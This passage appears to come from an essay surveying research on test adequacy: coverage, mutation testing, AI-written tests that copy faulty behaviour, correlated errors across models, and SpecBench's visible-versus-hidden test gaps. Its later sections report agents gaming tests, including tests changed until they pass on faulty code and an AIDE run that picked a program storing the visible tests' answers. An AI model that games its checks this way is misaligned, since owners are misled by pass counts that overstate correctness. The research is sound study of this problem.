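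Six years later, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues tried to settle the matter in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen et al., 2020). They argue that researchers should not hold suite size fixed in this way, because developers don't set out to write exactly 300 tests or build a suite by drawing tests at random. Tests also vary in size, since one may contain a single assertion and another dozens. The paper cites an earlier finding that developers who write a check for a newly discovered defect are as likely to strengthen an existing test as to add a new one. If so, about half of such improvements leave the number of tests unchanged.

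They also object on statistical grounds. Suite size and coverage rise together, so holding one fixed removes most of the variation in the other and necessarily weakens its correlation with anything else. If the two were perfectly correlated, all suites of the same size would have the same coverage, and no correlation could be calculated.

A separate problem arises when the outcome is a plain yes or no, such as whether a suite detected a particular real fault. A correlation with such an outcome cannot reach 1. If a fraction p of the suites detect the fault and the other measure follows a normal distribution, the largest possible correlation is

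r_max = e^(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. At p = 0.5 the limit is about 0.8, and at p = 0.1 or 0.9 it is 0.58. For one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detected it. A random tenth of the tests includes at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time, so even a perfect relationship would have a correlation of only 0.56. At that suite size, 15% of the 231 faults that Chen and colleagues examined had a limit below 0.1. A researcher who applied the usual labels would call every one of those relationships weak.

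The ceiling is a strong objection to a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, who found that mutation scores had little relation to the detection of real faults when suite size was held fixed. It does not apply to the 2014 correlations, because the share of mutants caught is not a yes-or-no outcome. The other objections do apply to them, chiefly that random draws of equal size are a poor model of how people write tests. Neither side claims that full coverage guarantees a good suite.

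### Test suites by AI models

Zhao and colleagues repeated the 2014 and 2018 analyses on test suites written by AI models. They chose 318 methods in which a developer had fixed a bug from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects with the faulty and repaired versions of each program. Eleven models, mostly from 2025, wrote the tests, and because some could work with or without extended reasoning, there were 13 settings. For each method, each setting produced one suite from the repaired code and another from the faulty code, for a total of 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one.

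For tests written from the repaired code, the two measures ranked models well. The table gives Pearson's r, another correlation coefficient that runs from −1 to 1, between each model's average on a measure and the share of bugs its tests detected.

| Measure | All tests | Ten tests per suite |
|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Statement coverage | 0.62 | 0.59 |

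The correlation between coverage and bugs detected was much weaker among suites written by the same model, typically below 0.2 in random groups of 100 suites. Mutation scores were also only weakly correlated with bugs detected. A likely reason is that a more capable model both covers more branches and finds more bugs, while differences among one model's suites come mostly from the code it is testing. Average branch coverage could therefore help somebody choose between two models, but it would be little help to an owner who uses one agent and wants to know which parts of the program have the better tests.

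The strong correlations are also based on only 13 data points and on averaging the scores of individual methods. When the researchers instead added up all the branches or mutants across methods, which gave long methods more weight, the correlation fell to 0.54 for branch coverage and 0.62 for the mutation score.

The number of tests mattered much less than in 2014. Across all models' suites, its correlation with the raw mutation score was 0.03. Between models, its correlation with bugs detected was about 0.4, which could be due to chance in such a small sample. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model writes as many tests as a method seems to need, so a large suite mainly indicates a complicated method. In the earlier studies, suites were random samples of a project's tests, so larger suites covered more of the project.

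When the model saw the faulty code, however, coverage was only weakly related to whether a suite detected the bug, both within and between models, partly because a model may copy the faulty behaviour into its tests' expected results. The researchers could not calculate mutation scores, since the tests that find the bug fail on the original program. An agent that writes a program and then reads its own code to write the tests is also working from faulty code whenever the program has a bug.

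Many papers on AI-written tests also report how many of the tests compile and pass. Zhao and colleagues recommend treating this as a measure of cost-effectiveness, because less of the model's output is wasted when more tests are usable. They warn against treating it as a measure of how many bugs the tests can find. Their experiment gave the models code and no separate specification, so the correlations might be different for tests written from a description of what the program should do.

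A second study from 2026 used newer models and another language. For *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) gave 100 small Python classes to ten model settings, including versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with four prompts. They compared the resulting 4,000 test suites with 100 written by people.

Only 2,099 of the 4,000 suites completed mutation testing and received a score. The others failed to import the class, crashed or ran out of time. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had the highest completion rate, at 78%, while the rate for one DeepSeek setting was only 16.5%. The remaining figures describe only the suites that completed, so a model's high average may come from a small and perhaps easy selection of classes.

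Coverage barely separated those suites. Median line coverage was 100% for every combination of model and prompt. Mutation scores varied more, and Al-Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely they followed the other measures:

| Measure | Correlation with mutation score |
|---|---|
| Line coverage | 0.11 |
| Branch coverage | 0.10 |
| Number of tests | −0.31 |
| Number of assertions | −0.27 |
| Lines of test code | −0.39 |
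| Pass rate | 0.40 |

The low figures for coverage are partly a ceiling effect. Tests cannot catch bugs in code they don't run, but when nearly every suite has full coverage, the small differences that remain cannot predict much. Coverage is similarly limited as a measure for an owner whose agent routinely reaches 100%.

An extra test that passes on the original program can only increase the number of mutants caught or leave it unchanged, so the negative figures for size do not mean that adding tests makes a suite worse. The figures may be negative because models write more tests for difficult classes, where more mutants escape. Comparing suites written for the same classes gives a better idea of how much the extra tests helped. For 52 classes, Claude Opus wrote an average of 56 tests per class without its extended reasoning and 32 with it. The larger suites, with about three-quarters more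 tests, caught 94.3% of the mutants, while the smaller ones caught 93.2%.

### The correlation with the pass rate

Of the measures in the table, only the pass rate has more than a slight positive relationship with the mutation score. Its figure of 0.40 is far higher than the figure for coverage. This is the hardest result for critics of pass counts to explain, especially those who hold that passing tests carry no information.

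Part of the explanation is that the pass rate mainly measured how well the models wrote tests. Al-Ahmad and colleagues do not define the pass rate exactly, but elsewhere they use the term for the share of generated suites that run successfully. They ran new tests against finished classes from a curated benchmark, so a failure most likely came from a mistake in the test, such as a bad import or a wrong prediction of the result. It is plausible that a model that understands a class well enough to predict its results also writes tests that detect changes to the class.

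The owner of an agent-built program doesn't know whether it is correct and uses the pass rate to judge it. In that situation, a new test that fails may be the most valuable one in the suite. The shop's faulty program with its three tests would also fit the correlation perfectly, since its pass rate and mutation score would both be 100%.

In these data, a higher pass rate went with a higher mutation score, but a larger number of tests went with a lower one. When almost every test passes, the number of passing tests is close to the size of the suite, so the finding doesn't support using that number as a measure of progress.

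Finally, a correlation of 0.40 is moderate. A straight-line prediction from the pass rate would account for 16% of the variation in mutation scores (0.40 squared). The correlation was also measured across different suites at one moment, so it isn't evidence of what happens to a single program as its pass count rises from month to month. It is fair to read a high pass rate for new tests on code that people already trust as a modest sign that the tests are competent.

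### Mutation testing at Google

A mutation score is one number for a whole suite, but each surviving mutant also points to a specific line. If nobody had yet tested the order of 100, a programmer who saw the `>=` mutant survive would ask what such an order should cost and find the answer in the shop's rule. Benchmark makers also use surviving mutants to find gaps in their tests.

Google has shown surviving mutants to its programmers since 2014. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes the system and its effects. When a programmer submits a change for review, the system creates mutants only in changed lines that tests already run. It makes at most one mutant per line, shows no more than seven per file, and skips code such as logging statements, where a test would be pointless. The programmer and the reviewer then see the mutants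 that survived the existing tests. The reviewer can ask for a test, and either can object that a mutant is not worth one.

The researchers examined almost 15 million mutants from six years of work, and compared the files containing them with files from projects that showed programmers only their line coverage. The more often programmers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they changed along with it, with a rank correlation of 0.9, against −0.24 in the files with coverage alone. The tests also seem to have improved, since new mutants in a file became less likely to survive as it accumulated reports (a correlation of −0.50). That would not happen if programmers had written each test narrowly to catch one reported mutant.

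Projects chose whether to use the system, so teams that opted in may have cared more about testing to begin with. Petrović and colleagues found that neither larger changes nor a push for more coverage explained the trend.

They also examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that programmers had already fixed, checking whether the old tests had missed a mutant near each bug that the tests accompanying the fix would catch. This was true of 1,043 bugs, or about 70%. In those cases the system could have flagged the gap when the bug was introduced, though nobody knows how many programmers would have acted on the warning. A coverage report would not have revealed the gap, because existing tests already ran that code.

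These benefits depend on someone knowing or finding out what the code should do. Google's programmers and reviewers can look at a surviving mutant and discover that the original code is wrong. A coding agent told to eliminate surviving mutants may do the same, but it may also copy the program's current output into a test, which eliminates the mutant even if that output is wrong.

### Equivalent mutants, cost and real faults

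Some mutants behave identically to the original program, so no test suite can catch them. Inozemtseva and Holmes give the example of a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one and stops when the counter equals 10. A mutant that stops when the counter is 10 or more behaves the same way. No general procedure can identify all of these "equivalent" mutants, so a score of 85% may reflect gaps in the tests, equivalent mutants, or both. Someone must inspect the surviving mutants by hand or make an assumption about them. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant the developers' full suite missed was equivalent, which removed up to 35% of a project's mutants and gave the full suite a score of 100% by definition. They acknowledge that this overestimates the number of equivalent mutants.

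Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing time, because every mutant needs its own run of the relevant tests. If a suite takes ten minutes and a program has 10,000 mutants, running the whole suite on each of them would keep one machine busy for about 69 days. Google runs 500 million tests a day, not counting mutants, which is why its system tests only a small sample of them. This sampling appears to lose little information. When Petrović and colleagues generated every mutant they could for the lines involved in the 1,502 bugs, they found that in more than 90% of lines with several mutants, the tests caught either all of them or none.

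The largest doubt is whether mutants resemble the mistakes that programmers and agents make. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, studied 357 real faults in five Java programs. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more of the real faults, even after the researchers allowed for coverage. But a mutant is one small change, and real faults are often bigger. The median fix in Google's sample affected three files and 46.5 lines. Mutation testing relies on the observation that tests that catch small faults usually catch larger ones too.

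Earlier studies found no corresponding mutant for about 27% of real faults, close to the 30% in Google's sample. Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of the bugs that had no corresponding mutant. More or stronger kinds of mutant might have helped with 27 of them. The researchers could think of no suitable kind for the other 23, because the fault lay in something like a configuration file or a higher-level specification. They conclude that mutation testing can help assess whether programmers have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not "whether the correct algorithm is implemented".

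Missing features are the extreme case, because coverage and mutation tools can only measure code that exists. Suppose the shop also promised free delivery on orders above 150, but the agent never implemented it. The coverage and mutation scores could both stay at 100%.

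## Experiments on tests written by the AI that wrote the code

Coverage and mutation scores don't measure whether the expected values in a test suite are correct. When a coding agent writes the tests, a language model supplies those values, and researchers have measured how often these values repeat the program's mistakes.

### How a fault gets into its own test

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and everything already in the session influences the next piece. Suppose an agent has just written the shop's faulty line, `if total > 100`. That line is still in the session when the model writes a test for an order of 100, and working through it gives an exact answer, 100. The shop's rule may be in the session too, but it is in English, so the model has to interpret it again.

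The same wrong test can come about in two other ways. The model may have misread the rule from the start and would expect 100 even without seeing the code. Or it may write the right test, expecting 90, see it fail, and change the test instead of the program. Many test-generation tools do this by design, as Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) point out in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. The tools assume that the code is correct, so they repair or discard any new test that fails, including tests that expose bugs.

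Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, looked for this influence in code from 24 open-source Java projects. They gave four models a test and the code it checks, and asked whether the test's assertion was correct. Then they put a small fault into the code and asked again. The assertion was correct both times, so a model judging it by the intended behaviour would have given the same answer. The table shows how often each model accepted the correct assertion when it could read the whole class and its documentation.

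| Model | Correct code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |

Most of these models, all now old, judged poorly even when the code was correct. Faulty code lowered their accuracy by a further 7 to 16 percentage points.

Names in the tests also affected the answers. When the researchers replaced a developer's descriptive test names, such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, with `test0` and gave the variables similarly uninformative names, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. The model had apparently been relying on the descriptive names, which indicate what the developer intended.

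A follow-up, *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), measured the effect on whole test suites. Five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote ten programs for each task in three collections of short Python problems. From the programs that ran but gave some wrong output, the researchers chose the one for each task that failed the fewest reference tests, excluding any that failed more than half, so that the remaining faults were ones tests could easily miss. The models then wrote tests. A suite detected a fault if one of its tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

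Models detected 25% of the faults when they saw only the task description, and about 14% when they wrote tests in a session where the faulty program appeared as their own earlier answer. Every model did worse in the second condition, by between 7.9 percentage points (Llama 3.3) and 17.7 percentage points (GPT-4.1-mini).

Other conditions help identify the cause. Fault detection was 13.2 points lower on average when a fresh session saw both the description and the code than when it saw only the description. Removing the description as well lowered detection by only another 1.9 points, so the models made little use of it once they had the code. Asking them to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check their own tests afterwards did not close the gap.

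Claude Haiku wrote 7,789 tests when it had the code and instructions to check its work, and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set detected more faults. Line coverage was above 95% for every model, whether the tests were written from the description alone or in the shared session. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the other tests, but when they did, they were more likely to check for the right result. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore suspect that the quality of the assertions made the difference.

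When faults are this hard to detect, a full set of passes is weak evidence under either condition that a program is correct. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of containing such a fault, and a correct program passes all its tests. If the test suite detects 14% of such faults, a full set of passes raises the chance that the program is correct from 50% to about 54%. If it detects 25%, the chance rises to 57%. These figures would be higher for faults that are easier to detect, and might be higher with larger models, since all five models were small or inexpensive.

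### What the model could read

*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) reports a more encouraging result, based on ten real bugs from a Java library. The researchers wrote a plain-language requirement for each bug, based on the change that had fixed it. Five models then wrote code to compute the expected results. They saw the requirement and basic details such as the method's name and inputs, but none of the program's code. The researchers compared the models' results with a reference they had written from the same requirement, and with the program itself.

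| Model | Agreement with the requirement | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3 | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen-3 | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3n | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 64.4% |

Four of the five models agreed more with the requirement, by at most about three points. The gap could hardly have been large, because the reference and the program agreed with each other on 95.8% of the test cases. The requirements also described exactly the behaviour that had once gone wrong, which a specification written before anybody knew of the bug might not mention.

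This result doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because Ma and Eisty's models had no code to copy. The best evidence that reading the code causes the difference is still the follow-up by Konstantinou and colleagues, which kept the models and tasks the same and changed only the material the models were given.

An experiment with 36 real Java bugs seems to show the opposite. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) removed the assertions from tests that had exposed these bugs and asked two models to write new ones. When the models saw only the rest of the test, they produced an assertion that failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code in 40.7% of attempts. When they could also read the faulty class, they did so in 53.6% of attempts.

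Most of that gain came from more assertions compiling. The share that compiled rose from 49% to 76%, presumably because the models could look up the right names and types. Dividing the average success rate by the average compilation rate suggests that success among assertions that compiled fell from about 83% to 70%. This comparison is rough because the additional assertions that compiled may have been for harder cases. The researchers also supplied the input that triggers each bug, which a model writing a complete test has to find itself.

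Comments and names in a class can help a model test faulty code because they can indicate what the code should do. In one of the 36 bugs, the comment above the faulty method described a "deep copy", a duplicate that shares nothing with the original, but the code reused parts of the original. A model that read both had the requirement as well as the fault. Comments and names don't help in this way if the same model wrote them after misreading the specification.

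### Wrong tests over a project's history

A wrong test may do little harm if developers soon find and correct it. In October 2026 Charoosaei and colleagues reported on how long such tests last. They took 145 past pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They made 60,780 small faults in the code around these changes and kept those that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. For each remaining fault, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them, and allowed it up to six turns to write a passing test that covered the changed lines.

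The researchers ran each test on the faulty code and on the correct code. They call a test "fault-enforcing" if it passes on the faulty code and fails on the correct code.

| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Detects the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
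| Fails on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing component, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error. The generated test recorded the error as the expected behaviour.

The researchers put each test's fault into every later version of its project, up to 49 pull requests on, and reran the test. At the end, between 83% and 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed with the fault present. Almost all the others left the study because developers had rewritten the faulty code. Only seven of 2,480 tests later detected the fault. The projects' own tests detected 36% of the faults in SciPy at some later point, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

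In a harsher simulation, the researchers let faults accumulate until as many as 24 were present at once. The other faults made a test stop accepting its own fault in only 55 of 44,974 runs. A wrong expectation in the suite is therefore stable even when the program has many other bugs.

The design accounts for part of the imbalance between tests that enforce faults and tests that detect them. The model had to keep revising each test until it passed on the faulty code, so a test could detect the fault only if it was still failing when the turns ran out. An ordinary tool would have discarded that test. The persistence figures show that routine development rarely removes these tests. But the faults were artificial and the simulation had no users to complain about them, so the figures don't show how long a real bug would last.

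Such tests are arguably meant to preserve behaviour. Konstantinou and colleagues concluded in 2024 that assertions written by models suit regression testing. The assertions achieved mutation scores up to 2.96% higher than those of EvoSuite, an established test generator.

Tests copied from a program's current output are useful when people already have reason to trust the code. If a billing program has worked for years and an agent is about to rewrite it, a thousand such tests are an easy way to catch accidental changes. Some will record old mistakes, but the team can then correct those deliberately. Code that an agent has just written has no such record, and tests copied from its output will fail when the agent later fixes a bug as well as when it introduces one.

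### Whether agents' own tests help them

Tests might still help an agent while it works, even if they are weak evidence for the program's owner. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An issue counts as resolved if the agent's code passes the benchmark's own tests.

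How often a model wrote tests had little to do with how many issues it solved. Claude Opus 4.5 created new test files for 83.6% of the issues and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 created them for 2.4% and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four models and compared each model's results before and after the change.

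| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write new tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write new tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no new tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no new tests | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 followed the new instruction on almost every issue and solved 27 issues it had previously failed, but it also failed 27 it had previously solved. The two models told to write no new tests did slightly worse, and the drop could be real. For Kimi, the plausible range is from 6.4 points worse to 1.2 points better. But Kimi read 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and DeepSeek read 33% fewer.

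The test files may have made so little difference because the agents seem to have used many of them to see what the code was doing. All five models that wrote enough tests to compare used more statements that print a value than assertions that check one. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus averaged about 20 print statements and five assertions.

Agents also ran their new tests more often on the issues they failed to solve, an average of 6.45 times compared with 4.82 on the issues they solved. Frequent testing may therefore be a sign that the agent is stuck. Another benchmark, *SWE Atlas* (2026), has agents write tests and uses mutants to check whether those tests catch broken code. Better models wrote fewer and more precise tests on this benchmark.

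The projects in SWE-bench already had tests written by human developers, which the agents could run. Chen, Peng and colleagues counted only new test files, so their count would not show whether GPT-5.2 checked its work with existing tests or one-off commands. An agent that starts from an empty folder has no existing tests, so the tests it writes might help it more.

### A second author

If one author's code and tests share mistakes, the obvious remedy is a second author. Engineers considered this for aircraft, railway signals and nuclear reactors long before coding agents existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system compares or votes on their outputs. The predicted gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

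Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from one specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that they had checked thoroughly.

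Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst gave the right output more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. Version 3 failed 2,297 times and version 20, from the other university, failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about twice if their failures had been independent.

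About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check the angle they form, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, an assumption that fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification for any of these faults.

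Supporters of N-version programming objected to Knight and Leveson's experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Algirdas Avizienis blamed a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", while Mark Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests too few. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own published experiments. The critics also cited a later study that found only one pair of identical faults among 82 that programmers removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, so researchers have to count shared failures. A NASA group did so with 20 other programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics preferred, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed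 independently.

Joseph's objection about the definition of failure is stronger when the second program is used as an oracle. If two programs are wrong in different ways, comparing their outputs still reveals an error. The 1,255 shared failures include such cases, so they overstate how often comparing all the outputs would have missed an error.

Extra versions did help in the experiment. A single version failed on average about 700 times in a million, while groups of three that voted on the answer failed about 40 times. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed about once. A second author is therefore useful, but much less than one would expect if failures were independent. The same probably applies to people who write tests for someone else's program. Knight and Leveson expected them to repeat the programmers' common mistakes, and cited a study in which extensive testing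 was unlikely to find the faults that cause shared failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later added that minor differences in how teams develop software would probably not help much.

### Mistakes that different models share

AI models have made it easier to produce several versions of the same program, and the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this again. How well a second model checks the first depends on how often the two make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, especially among models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. The correlation was also higher among more accurate models, which are the ones a software owner would want to use.

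Two later papers measured how much the errors of different language models overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

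Neither study involved code, so the figures may not apply to it. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so models can agree on one by chance. A long program can go wrong in far more ways, although some choices within it, such as whether a limit means "above 100" or "100 or more", have only two plausible answers.

The legal study's results are also more encouraging for testing than for voting. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority was wrong on 15.7%, so in about nine out of ten of those cases some model gave the right answer. A vote discards that answer, but a tester can treat any disagreement as a reason to check the specification. The tester would then also have to check a large number of disagreements in which the majority was right.

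### Remedies

Starting a new session is the easiest remedy, but it probably achieves little if the new session reads the code. In the follow-up by Konstantinou and colleagues, fresh sessions that saw the faulty program did no better than sessions that appeared to have written it. Withholding the code helped. Using a different model as well should remove some of the shared misreadings and so make passing tests stronger evidence, but the studies of correlated errors suggest that many would remain. Some projects, such as the rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, also use separate AI reviewers.

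In the condition that Konstantinou and colleagues describe as writing the tests first, the models saw a description of what the code should do but not the code itself, and their tests detected only 25% of the faults. Even when the researchers made the descriptions vaguer, tests written without seeing the code detected 10.6 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the original description and the code.

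The experiment stopped once the tests were written. In practice, an agent would next write code to pass them, and a wrong test would lead it to write wrong code. If a test requires an order of 100 to cost 100, the model will implement that price and report a pass. Writing tests first prevents a fault in the code from spreading to the tests, but it doesn't help when the model misreads the specification or the specification doesn't define the expected result.

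A person who knows the rule can catch that kind of mistake. Charoosaei and colleagues advise reviewers to check each expected value against the specification or the description of the change rather than the program's output, but they did not measure how well this works. In the Daikon experiment described by Barr and colleagues, people misclassified half of the incorrect machine-proposed rules, so approval alone is a weak safeguard. It may help to ask the reviewer what an order of 100 should cost before showing them the test's expected value.

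Reviewing 10,000 tests at one minute each would also take a reviewer about four working weeks. A team could save time by reviewing only the tests of boundaries and rare cases, where a shared misreading is most likely, and those on which two models disagree, since the disagreement already reveals a mistake.

The last remedy is to require that a new test fail on the old code, as Aegis did long before coding agents existed. The AI company Cognition applies this rule in FrontierCode, a benchmark that measures whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's work. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* lists test quality among the benchmark's criteria, and The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes the requirement that an agent's own tests fail on the original, broken code.

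The rule works well when an agent is fixing a known bug, because tests that record the faulty behaviour or check nothing already pass on the old code.

Requiring a test to fail on the old code and pass on the new code offers almost no protection against a fault that the new code introduces. Charoosaei and colleagues ran their fault-enforcing tests on the code from before each pull request, and found the behaviour those tests accept in only 0.2% of the cases they could compare. In the other 99.8%, the tests would have met the requirement by failing on the old code and passing on the new, faulty code.

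## Experiments that compare visible tests with hidden ones

Tests that an agent never sees can catch faults that its own tests accept. Researchers use such tests to measure how far a pass count overstates the quality of a program. They write one specification and two sets of tests for it. The agent can run the visible tests while it works, and the researchers run the hidden tests only to judge the result. If v is the pass rate on the visible tests and h the pass rate on the hidden ones, then

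gap = v − h.

Suppose an agent gets the shop's discount rule and two visible tests, for orders of 50 and 200, while four hidden tests cover orders of 99, 100, 101 and 500. The faulty code that denies the discount at exactly 100 passes both visible tests and three of the hidden ones, so the gap between the two pass rates is 25 percentage points. A program that stored only the answers for 50 and 200 would pass both visible tests and none of the hidden ones, a gap of 100 points.

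Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target, is a reason to expect a gap between results on visible and hidden tests. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. If inspectors judge a school by its exam results, for example, its teachers may drop whatever isn't in the exam. Likewise, the visible pass rate may be a fair guide to a program's quality until an agent starts working to raise it.

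AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, such as writing a program that contains the tests' answers instead of solving the problem. Goodhart's law is broader because it also covers measures that lose their value when nobody exploits them.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating system kernel. The researchers' reference versions of these two programs have about 1,500 and 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent received a specification, some skeleton code and a set of visible tests. The tasks had an average of 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones.

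Each visible test checks one feature, and most hidden tests combine several. In the database task, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. A hidden test may require all three in one query. According to the specification given to the agent, people will use the features together. The reference version passes both sets of tests, so a perfect score is possible.

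The researchers ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with several other models. In each of about 2,000 runs, an outer program called the agent repeatedly and chose which version of the code it should work on next. There were three ways of choosing:

- Linear always continues from the latest version and submits the last one.
- Autoresearch also works along a single line, but keeps the version with the best visible pass rate so far.
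- AIDE builds a tree of versions and branches from the most promising one, again judged by the visible tests.

Visible pass rates were close to 100% for every model, while hidden pass rates differed widely. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had smaller gaps between the two rates, but even the strongest had some gap. Claude Code's average gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three methods. An owner who saw only the visible results could not have told the better programs from the worse ones.

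The largest gaps grew with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference version. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. This trend is a reason to be more careful with large programs, but size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so the trend can't be used to predict the gap for a particular program.

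Size may also be only part of the cause, because the larger tasks had hardly any more visible tests than the small ones.

| Lines in reference version | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 5 |
| 25,000 or more | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1 |

A team that adds tests as its program grows might see a smaller increase. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave agents extra visible tests that combined features, some of them as difficult as the hidden ones. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several others. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, so the remaining 9 points represent a single test. Extra tests seem to help when an agent could have combined the features but had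 no reason to check, and to do little when the combination is hard to build.

### The gap as the agent keeps working

The researchers measured the gap at each step of the search and found that it did not reliably shrink with more work, as it should if it only meant that a program was unfinished. The typical gap, averaged over the middle half of the runs, never reached zero for any agent. Codex and Claude Code started with fairly small gaps that grew in the later steps. The worst gaps persisted throughout and often widened.

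Of the three methods, Autoresearch is most like a project whose pass count can only go up, because its recorded score cannot fall. The typical gap between its visible and hidden test results stayed flatter than with the other two methods, but remained above zero.

The hidden pass rate equals the visible rate minus the gap, so if the visible rate doesn't fall and the gap stays the same, the hidden rate can't fall either. But once the visible rate is close to 100%, it can barely rise, and with a constant gap neither can the hidden rate. For the typical run, keeping the best version therefore seems to have prevented decline without fixing the remaining faults. Results also varied by agent. Codex had a larger gap with Autoresearch than with either of the other two methods, while OpenCode got better hidden results with Autoresearch than with AIDE.

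The method doesn't protect the hidden score in any individual run, because it never measures it. An AIDE run on the C compiler task shows how badly a choice based on visible tests can turn out. It produced these two versions, among others:

| Version | Visible | Hidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine compiler of 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| A program that stored the answers to the visible tests | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

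AIDE selected the second version, as would any method that ranks by visible score. The program's owner would have seen the visible score rise by 44 points while the hidden score fell by 43. The gap between the two scores can also mislead if read without the hidden score, because some programs for this task had a gap of zero only because they didn't work at all.

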